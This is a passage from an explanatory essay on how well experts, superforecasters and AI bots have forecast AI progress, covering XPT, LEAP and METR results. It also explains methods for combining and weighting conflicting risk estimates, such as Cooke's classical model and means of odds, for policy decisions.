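The second forecaster needs wider ranges, and the third needs to shift theirs up. Luck also affects how many outcomes fall inside the ranges. On 40 unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster could easily have anywhere from 14 to 26 outcomes inside. On only four, they would have none inside 1 time in 16.

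Good coverage alone also doesn't make forecasts useful. If someone gave extremely wide ranges for half the questions and extremely narrow ones for the rest, about half the outcomes would fall inside. So researchers usually check coverage alongside a score that rewards accuracy.

### The first results from the XPT

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the 2022 forecasts with what happened. Four of the results concerned AI: three benchmark scores and a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome.

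| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. If the figures are the chances each group gave to progress at least this fast, all four outcomes fell above the superforecasters' 75th percentile. Two fell above the experts' 75th percentile, one fell on it, and one fell between their 25th and 75th percentiles.

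The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. In all six cases, the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did. The experts may therefore have done better on AI partly because they tend to expect technology to change quickly, which happened to be right for AI.

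Across all the resolved questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own field were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, and the differences between groups weren't statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, with a score 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant's, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

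Individual experts and superforecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that continued the current trend. The formulas had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, such as attacks with biological weapons, or quantities that change slowly. The no-change formula did well overall because of this mix of questions, but it would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks.

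The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it also beat the no-change formula, but it didn't beat the trend. Combining forecasts cancels errors in opposite directions. If one forecast is 10 points too high and another is 10 points too low, their average is exactly right, but if both are 10 points too low, so is their average. On AI, most of the errors were in the same direction.

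The results gave no clear sign that people who forecast the near future well were more or less worried about the distant future. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A modest relationship could still exist, because a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill, and noise pulls correlations towards zero. If the true correlation were 0.3 and only a quarter of the variation in scores reflected lasting skill, the expected correlation would be 0.15, which could easily fail to reach statistical significance in a study of 169 people.

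### Two decades of political forecasts

A much longer record comes from politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 82,000 probability forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on political and economic trends for a living. The questions typically had three possible answers, such as that a country's economic growth would rise, fall or stay about the same.

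Specialists forecasting on their own subject did hardly better than people Tetlock called "dilettantes", who were well-read but had expertise in other subjects. Both groups did better than undergraduates working from short briefings, but neither beat simple rules that extended recent trends. So some knowledge helped, but knowing more than someone who follows the news carefully added very little. In the XPT, too, the public did much worse than the informed groups, whose results were close together.

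Tetlock's experts were also far too sure of themselves. About 15% of the events they said had no chance of happening did happen, and about 25% of the events they called certain did not. Their extreme forecasts were still informative. With three possible answers, an answer is right a third of the time on average, and the ones experts ruled out were right less than half as often as that.

(Those percentages can't be applied to extinction. Tetlock's experts were ruling out fairly ordinary events, so a person who gives human extinction a 0% chance may be overconfident without the true figure being anywhere near 15%.)

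Forecasters' style of thinking mattered more than how much they knew. Tetlock borrowed the terms "hedgehogs" for people who explain most things with one big idea and "foxes" for people who combine many smaller ones. Hedgehogs made more extreme and less accurate forecasts, and did worst on long-range questions in their own speciality. They seem to have used their knowledge to find more arguments for conclusions they already held. Foxes gained a little from their expertise. Whether people's ranges improve with study may therefore depend on how they treat contrary evidence.

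### A Millennium Prize problem, early

LEAP's forecasts are newer, and most of its questions haven't closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* was written before the panel's most accurate members had been identified, though there was a plan to do so. The median forecasts it reports for a hard programming benchmark were low, but a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030. Some of the panel's other forecasts can already be compared with events.

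LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts between 18 August and 15 September 2025. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Live Science reported that month in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours.

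The median expert gave this at most a 10% chance of happening as early as it did, so the true date would have fallen outside a range from that expert's 10th to 90th percentile.

One such miss favours people who gave a higher figure, but it doesn't prove bad calibration, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Someone who had said 40% by 2027 would get a Brier score of 0.36, compared with 0.81 for someone who said 10% (lower is better). An observer who had thought the two equally likely to be the better guide to AI in mathematics should now think the first four times as likely as the second. The miss is a little harder to excuse because the panel answered only weeks after AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad.

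Progress on FrontierMath, the research group Epoch AI's benchmark of very difficult math problems, was also faster than expected. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert predicted a best score of 75% by 2030 on its first three tiers, while the median member of the public predicted 50%. Only 23% of experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5*. The best score on those tiers is probably higher now, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% on the harder fourth tier in September.

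The experts were closer than the public, but AI passed their forecast about four years early. Errors in the test explain part of the difference. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed twelve that June, and Digital Applied (2026) reports that scores rose across the board, probably because the old version had marked some correct answers as wrong. If a fifth of the official answers had been wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only 80%, and a forecast of 75% would have meant predicting near-perfect performance. Panelists could have allowed for the possibility that the test had errors, though hardly for the size of those errors, which nobody had measured.

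### Forecasting the length of tasks

In April and May 2026, LEAP's panel forecast a measure that METR uses to track AI's ability to do software work. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve for how an AI system's success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 80% time horizon as the task length at which the system's predicted success rate is 80%. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours, and the AI system may finish them much faster.

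The best 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours for the end of 2026, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November, with new tests of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week presumably refers to METR's usual headline measure, the 50% horizon. In METR's original 2025 results, the 80% horizon was roughly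 a fifth as long. If that ratio still holds, a 40-hour week at 50% success corresponds to about 8 hours at 80% success, more than twice what any of the three groups predicted.

Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which is close to the average pace since 2019. Doubling every 3.6 months would give 7.6 hours. The panel's medians suggest that the forecasts went wrong because panelists extended the long-run trend when the recent trend was much steeper, though some may have reached the same number another way.

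One specialist's range looked wrong within months, though it is hard to be certain that it was. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who now works at METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours for the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and by February another had reached about 12. In March, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

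A working week is about 40 hours, the top of the January range that Cotra had abandoned. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it should end the year above that range but probably well short of 100 hours. The January range may therefore have been only slightly too low, and the correction may have been too large.

The true value may still have fallen within the experts' range, because the measurements are very uncertain. The February estimate of 12 hours had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that its tests were unreliable above 16 hours because it had too few long tasks, and its November update added longer ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An estimate of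 40 hours could then become anything from 17 to 92 hours. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the finding of rapid growth is much more reliable than any particular horizon estimate.

Some of the disagreement is about what the measure represents. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's results with company data on how well AI does real research work. Naam uses an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for September 2026, extrapolated from a general index of AI capability. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which would make those figures about 12 and 9 minutes.

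The 26.7-hour figure is not a METR measurement. Using the rough figure of 8 hours instead would give ratios of about 40 and 53, which are still very large. METR cautions that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. A person who forecast AI's benchmark scores too low in 2025 may therefore have forecast its usefulness at work about right, or too high.

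### Too narrow, too low or one mistake?

On AI benchmarks, forecasters seem to have missed more because their central forecasts were too low than because their ranges were too narrow. The four XPT results allow a rough check, assuming each group's probabilities followed a bell curve. The outcomes were on average 1.4 standard deviations above the superforecasters' central forecasts and about 0.75 above the experts'. If the curves were wide enough, the typical miss (the square root of the average squared miss) should be about one standard deviation. It was about 1.5 for superforecasters and 0.9 for experts.

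On these four questions, the experts as a group gave ranges wide enough to allow for errors as large as the ones they made, though their central forecasts were off. Superforecasters would have needed to raise their forecasts, widen their ranges by about half, or do some of each.

The probabilities seem to be group averages, so this check applies to the group's pooled distribution. Individual experts' ranges were probably narrower and missed more often. An expert who was sure that progress would be slow did badly, even if averaging in a colleague's forecast of rapid progress made the group look well calibrated.

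Four questions also provide much less evidence than they seem to. If the results were independent, a calibrated group would see all four land in its top quarter only once in 256 times. But the same language models took most of these tests, and whatever improved their mathematics probably also helped them read long texts. If one surprise caused all four results, the chance is 1 in 4. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent results:

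equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of results and r is the correlation between their errors. With four results and a correlation of 0.8, which is only a guess, the answer is about 1.2.

The same caution applies to the comparison between groups. Multiplying the four ratios in the XPT table suggests that the outcomes were 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If the four results amount to one surprise, the fair figure is closer to 3. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help with this, because people who all continue the same outdated trend make the same mistake.

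The LEAP misses add more evidence than another benchmark from 2024 would have, because forecasters had had time to learn from the earlier misses. By September 2025, anyone following the subject knew that AI had beaten the 2022 forecasts, yet the panel's medians were too low again. However, the two panels had different members, and the newer misses are also related to each other. If each round counts as one surprise in the top quarter, a calibrated group would have two in a row 1 time in 16. This is moderate evidence that informed people have been forecasting AI benchmark results too low.

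The misses are also a biased sample, because a question about whether something will happen by 2040 can have an answer in 2026 only if the answer is yes. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 10% chance of happening by 2027, about ten will happen, and someone who looks only at those ten will think the forecaster was always too cautious. The Millennium Prize, FrontierMath and Olympiad medal results all have this problem. The XPT benchmark scores and the task lengths for the end of 2026 don't, because researchers had fixed those dates in advance, and the forecasts were too low there as well.

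The right correction depends on what someone forecasts. People who forecast technology in general have seen AI progress faster than expected and carbon capture much more slowly. Ranges that are too narrow produce misses in both directions, so these forecasters should widen theirs at both ends. People who forecast only AI benchmarks have seen forecasts that were too low, and should mostly raise their central forecasts. People who forecast AI's effect on jobs or growth have little reason yet to make either correction, because higher benchmark scores don't show how quickly firms will change the way they work.

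More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, including some on labour force participation and on software's share of the US economy. Another is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the domain experts 9%.

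## Whose judgments to weight, and how

By the end of the 2023 collaboration, the median concerned participant put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. A government setting safety rules now can't wait to see who is right. If it wants a single figure, it has to decide how much weight to give each forecast and which formula to use to combine them.

### Combining 20% and 0.12%

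The most familiar formula is the arithmetic mean, the weighted average of the probabilities. Another is the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so 20% becomes 0.25 and 0.12% becomes about 0.0012. With equal weights, the combined odds are the square root of the product of the two odds, about 0.0173, which correspond to a probability of 1.7%.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
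|---|---|---|
| Equal | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| Three to one for the higher forecast | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| Three to one for the lower forecast | 5.1% | 0.45% |

The formula for combining judgments matters as much as the weights. Two people who disagree about whom to trust can still nearly agree about the risk. Someone who gives the concerned group three times the weight and combines odds gets 6.2%, while someone who gives the sceptics three times the weight and averages probabilities gets 5.1%. And if a safety measure is justified only when the risk is above 2%, two people who both use equal weights can disagree about it because they chose different formulas.

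The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks one of the groups is right but can't tell which. If each has a 50% chance of being right, the probability of catastrophe is 10.1%. The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who thinks both groups are reading the same evidence imperfectly, because evidence multiplies odds. If new evidence multiplies both groups' odds by four, it also multiplies their geometric mean by four, so the order of updating and combining doesn't matter. With the arithmetic mean, the same evidence gives 25% if the groups update before their forecasts are combined, and 31% if the combined forecast is updated instead. The two results match only if the evidence also shifts weight towards the concerned group, which thought that evidence more likely.

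Each formula is sensitive to a different kind of error. If the sceptics had said 0.0012%, the arithmetic mean would have stayed at about 10%, but the geometric mean would have fallen to 0.17%. A single answer of zero would have made the geometric mean zero. If the concerned group had said 40%, the arithmetic mean would have doubled to about 20%, while the geometric mean would have risen only to 2.8%. People find it hard to tell one tiny probability from another, so the geometric mean's sensitivity to such differences is a serious weakness in forecasts of extinction.

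Extreme answers have little effect on the median, but it depends on how many people from each side take part. In the 2023 collaboration, the highest sceptic finished at 2% and the lowest concerned participant at 2.4%, so the median of all 22 participants was about 2.2%. If the organisers had recruited twice as many sceptics with similar views, the median would have fallen within the sceptics' range, whatever the concerned group said.

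When forecasts are ranges, the method of averaging also matters. Suppose one person expects robotaxis to provide 0–10% of trips and another expects 40–50%. Averaging their distributions keeps both possibilities, but averaging their percentiles gives a range of 20–30%, which neither thinks possible. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that averaging percentiles gave significantly miscalibrated ranges in 18 of 33 studies.

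### Weighting by reputation

Committees often give more weight to members with better credentials. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested whether this makes sense in six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. Participants privately rated how well they and everyone else would do on questions about the workshop's subject. They then answered five to ten questions about facts the organisers could check, discussed their answers and answered again.

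The experts agreed about who should do well. Their self-ratings correlated at 0.85 with their colleagues' ratings of them, even though some groups had heard only a one-minute introduction from each person. Colleagues gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience. But the ratings barely predicted accuracy, and the relationship was not statistically significant in any workshop.

Reputation and accuracy may still be weakly related, because groups of 13 to 25 people are too small to reveal a weak relationship. In five of the six workshops, better-regarded people were at least slightly more accurate in the final round. The average correlation across all six, weighted by group size, is about 0.18, so reputation would account for roughly 3% of the variation in accuracy.

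Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average answer was about as accurate as the most highly regarded person's, or more accurate. The comparison slightly favors the group, because it uses the group's average after discussion but that person's answers from before it, and discussion improved accuracy in every workshop.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* reports similar results from a later exercise on managing natural resources. Among the 76 participants, title, employer, age and previous advisory work did not clearly predict performance. People who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than those who hadn't. Both exercises tested estimates of facts, so credentials could matter more or less for forecasts about AI. Still, these results give little reason to weight a professor's forecast much more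 heavily than a junior researcher's.

### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to weight people by performance is the classical model, which Roger Cooke published in 1991. Researchers have used it to forecast sea-level rise and volcanic hazards, among other things. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each test question and each question of real interest, every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.
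2. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four bins. If an expert is calibrated, the bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The *calibration score* is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.
3. The *information score* measures how concentrated the expert's distributions are, compared with an even spread over a range that covers everybody's answers and the truth.
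4. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.
5. The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' distributions.

To get the calibration score, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum over the four bins of s × ln(s/p)

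N is the number of test questions, s is the share of true answers that fall in a bin, and p is the share that should fall there. A standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom) converts T to a probability.

Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 test questions, so each person's bins should contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers. Ben gives narrower ranges, and his information score is twice Ana's.

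| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| T | 1.8 | 12.4 |
| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 1 | 2 |
| Calibration × information | 0.62 | 0.012 |
| Weight | 98% | 2% |

Ben's 90% ranges contained the truth 60% of the time, compared with 80% for Ana's, so Ben gets almost no weight. Within a panel, calibration scores often differ by factors of hundreds or thousands, while information scores seldom differ by more than a few times. An expert whose ranges are too narrow therefore can't make up for poor calibration with a higher information score.

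The calibration score is reliable only if the test questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that questions with a common cause can make calibrated experts look badly miscalibrated, because one surprise puts many answers in the same bin. In three social-science studies, 18 to 21 test questions carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If Ana and Ben's 20 questions were equivalent to 12 independent ones, Ben's calibration score would rise to about 0.06 and Ben's weight to 13%.

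Tests made up of AI benchmarks would have this problem, as the XPT's four AI results did. Adding benchmarks would help only up to a point. Calleo calculates that if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions. Anyone using the model for AI forecasts should therefore also include questions about regulation, prices and how companies use AI.

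### Does weighting by performance work?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. Performance weights did better in 32 of them when the researchers used the same test questions to set the weights and to score the results. Cooke's earlier validation work had also done this, and *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that the result may not carry over to new questions.

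For a fairer test, Colson and Cooke set the weights using about 80% of the test questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the methods were equally good. Their typical advantage in the combined score was a factor of 1.4 in this test, down from 3.4.

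Performance weighting's advantage came from narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, its forecasts were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, but slightly less well calibrated. Someone who mainly wants to avoid being surprised might therefore prefer equal weights.

These comparisons also use the classical model's own score, calibration multiplied by information, which may favour weights based on the same formula. In a larger analysis that Colson and Cooke discuss, which used a different measure, the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth in 74% of comparisons.

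Some earlier checks had found little or no advantage for performance weights. Most of them removed one test question at a time, set the weights using the rest, and predicted the missing answer. Cooke argues that this method is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and it lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as good, so the combined forecast gives tails only a 32% chance when the missing answer is tails.

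Performance weights also need enough test questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) used Cooke's method to combine several AI models' answers to multiple-choice questions. With five test questions per subject, Cooke's method was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 86.5% for a method the paper calls global weighting. With fifty, Cooke's method was right 87.4% of the time and global weighting 86.8%. Cooke's method also takes a lot of work to use with human experts. Hanea and Nane call it "fairly demanding" in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

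The model could improve forecasts of the robotaxi share or economic growth, because researchers can write similar test questions. No test question resembles human extinction. Weighting forecasters by their short-range accuracy instead probably wouldn't change the combined risk estimate much, since the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between that accuracy and estimates of long-term risk in the XPT.

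### Specialists, superforecasters, both or neither

The case for giving specialists more weight is strongest if AI is changing the world too quickly for past patterns to be a good guide. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says this would be a reason to defer to people at the frontier of the field, because superforecasters earned their record in more regular times. Hadshar notes that there is limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects, long-range forecasts or unprecedented events. The specialists' smaller errors on AI benchmarks also support deferring to them, but being able to predict how fast AI will improve doesn't mean they can predict whether it will kill everyone.

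Superforecasters can reply that they have at least shown they can put accurate numbers on uncertain events, and that they didn't choose a career because they were worried about AI. They were also better than the experts at predicting other XPT participants' answers. In both groups, people who were good at this tended to give lower estimates of risk. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.24% among the fifth of the experts who predicted best, compared with 3% among all the AI experts.

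That is weak evidence, because the best fifth contained only five experts, and nobody knows whether people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting the distant future. Hadshar adds that superforecasters did better only at predicting each other's opinions. They are a small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so they may simply know each other's views.

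Combining the groups' judgments has the best record on questions with known answers, including those in the XPT. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four forecasting platforms. Collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas, and combining judgments can't correct a bias that everyone shares.

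Karger therefore resists assuming that the true risk of extinction lies somewhere between the two groups' answers. If people can't tell one in a million from one in a billion, the truth could be below both answers. Recruitment could also have biased the groups in either direction. Three superforecasters told Karger that they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks. Some of the most worried specialists may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part.

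Karger suggests testing a policy against both groups' figures instead of picking a group. If the policy is a good idea whether the risk is 0.3% or 3%, the disagreement doesn't affect it. If the answer changes, people should be less confident in the policy. This is sound advice for a first pass, but a government still has to choose when the answer changes. An arithmetic mean with roughly equal weights is a defensible default in those cases, because neither group has a relevant track record and the mean barely changes when a sceptic's already tiny estimate gets smaller. However, one very high estimate can dominate the mean, so the government should also check how its decision would change under other weights.

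### Agreement and confidence as guides

The XPT's 15 specialists in existential risk gave unusually similar estimates. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they reached those estimates independently. Karger recalls debates in the tournament in which an expert cited the risk estimates in the philosopher Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, and a superforecaster answered that this was one philosopher's opinion. If ten people take their estimate from Ord, they will agree, but the group has little more evidence than Ord had.

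The formula for counting correlated results also applies to people's estimates. If the errors of 15 specialists have a correlation of 0.5, the group counts as only about 1.9 independent specialists, and adding more specialists with the same correlation could never raise that above 2. The same adjustment applies to superforecasters who discuss their forecasts with each other. Organisers could ask people to name their main sources before combining their estimates. Agreement between people who used different evidence should count for more.

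Confidence is a poor basis for weights unless a record of resolved forecasts shows that it is justified. In the original robotaxi example, Ana forecast 10% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and Ben forecast 30% with a standard deviation of 15. If those standard deviations are accurate and the two forecasters' errors are independent, the best weights are inversely proportional to the variance, so Ana gets nine times Ben's weight and the combined forecast is 12%. But if Ana is overprecise and misses by as much as Ben does, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast should be 20%.

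### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast short-range questions about as accurately as very good human forecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI forecasting systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question. A gap at least that large would appear about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

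The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar conclusion in July 2026, using different questions, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best human forecasters still have an edge over individual bots. Professionals took the top four places on Metaculus's individual ranking but only six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

The Metaculus results also support weighting by performance. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points per question, far more than the team of the ten best did. Some of the difference between the two bot teams may be due to hindsight, if the ten were chosen for their performance on the same questions.

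Someone combining forecasts can use a good bot as a cheap extra opinion on questions that resolve within months. A bot can also answer thousands of these questions, which gives it a longer calibration record than most people acquire. But language models learn from much of the same text, so different bots may make the same mistakes. And their record, like the superforecasters', is weak evidence of how well they can forecast extinction by 2100.

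### Acting without a settled probability

A decision-maker may not need to choose between the forecasts at all. A measure that would halve the risk of a catastrophe is worth paying for if it costs less than half the probability times the loss. If the probability is 1%, the limit is 0.5% of the loss, and if it is 20%, the limit is 10%. A measure costing 0.2% of the loss is therefore worthwhile at either figure, and one costing 15% is worthwhile at neither. People who disagree about the probability have to argue only about measures that cost between 0.5% and 10%. (Someone who accepts the sceptics' 0.12% would pay no more than 0.06%, so fewer measures would satisfy everyone.)

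Participants in the XPT agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. Organisers asked them how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among threats to humanity. According to Hadshar, both experts and superforecasters gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of its risk differed widely. They disagreed more about how to divide a hypothetical $50 billion if nobody were spending anything yet. After the tournament, superforecasters put more of that money into preventing nuclear war than into AI. Karger suspects that the groups would also agree on some policies, such as making AI companies liable for harm, but the tournament didn't test this.

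A decision-maker can pay for better evidence on the measures that remain in dispute. Suppose a measure would halve the risk and cost 3% of the loss, so it is worthwhile if the probability of the loss is above 6%. A government that gives equal weight to estimates of 1% and 20% arrives at 10.5% and should adopt the measure. The expected benefit is 5.25% of the loss, or 2.25% after subtracting the cost.

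Suppose a forecasting question will resolve within a year, and its answer will shift the weights to 80:20 in favour of either the 20% or the 1% figure. If it favours 20%, the combined risk rises to 16.2%, and the measure is worth 5.1% of the loss after its cost. If it favours 1%, the combined risk falls to 4.8%, and the government saves money by dropping the measure, for a net gain of zero. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the average gain is 2.55% of the loss. This is 0.3% of the loss more than the government would gain by deciding without the answer, provided that waiting a year does no harm. For a catastrophe that would cost trillions of dollars, the difference is billions, far more than any forecasting project has cost.

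If a question's answer could shift the weights only to 60:40, the combined risk would be 12.4% or 8.6% and the government would adopt the measure either way, so answering that question alone would have no value here. Most of the cruxes in the 2023 collaboration were probably like this, since even the best would have closed only about 5% of the disagreement. Funders should therefore look first for questions that will be answered by a fixed date and on which the two sides expect different answers, and ask both sides beforehand what they would do in response to each answer.
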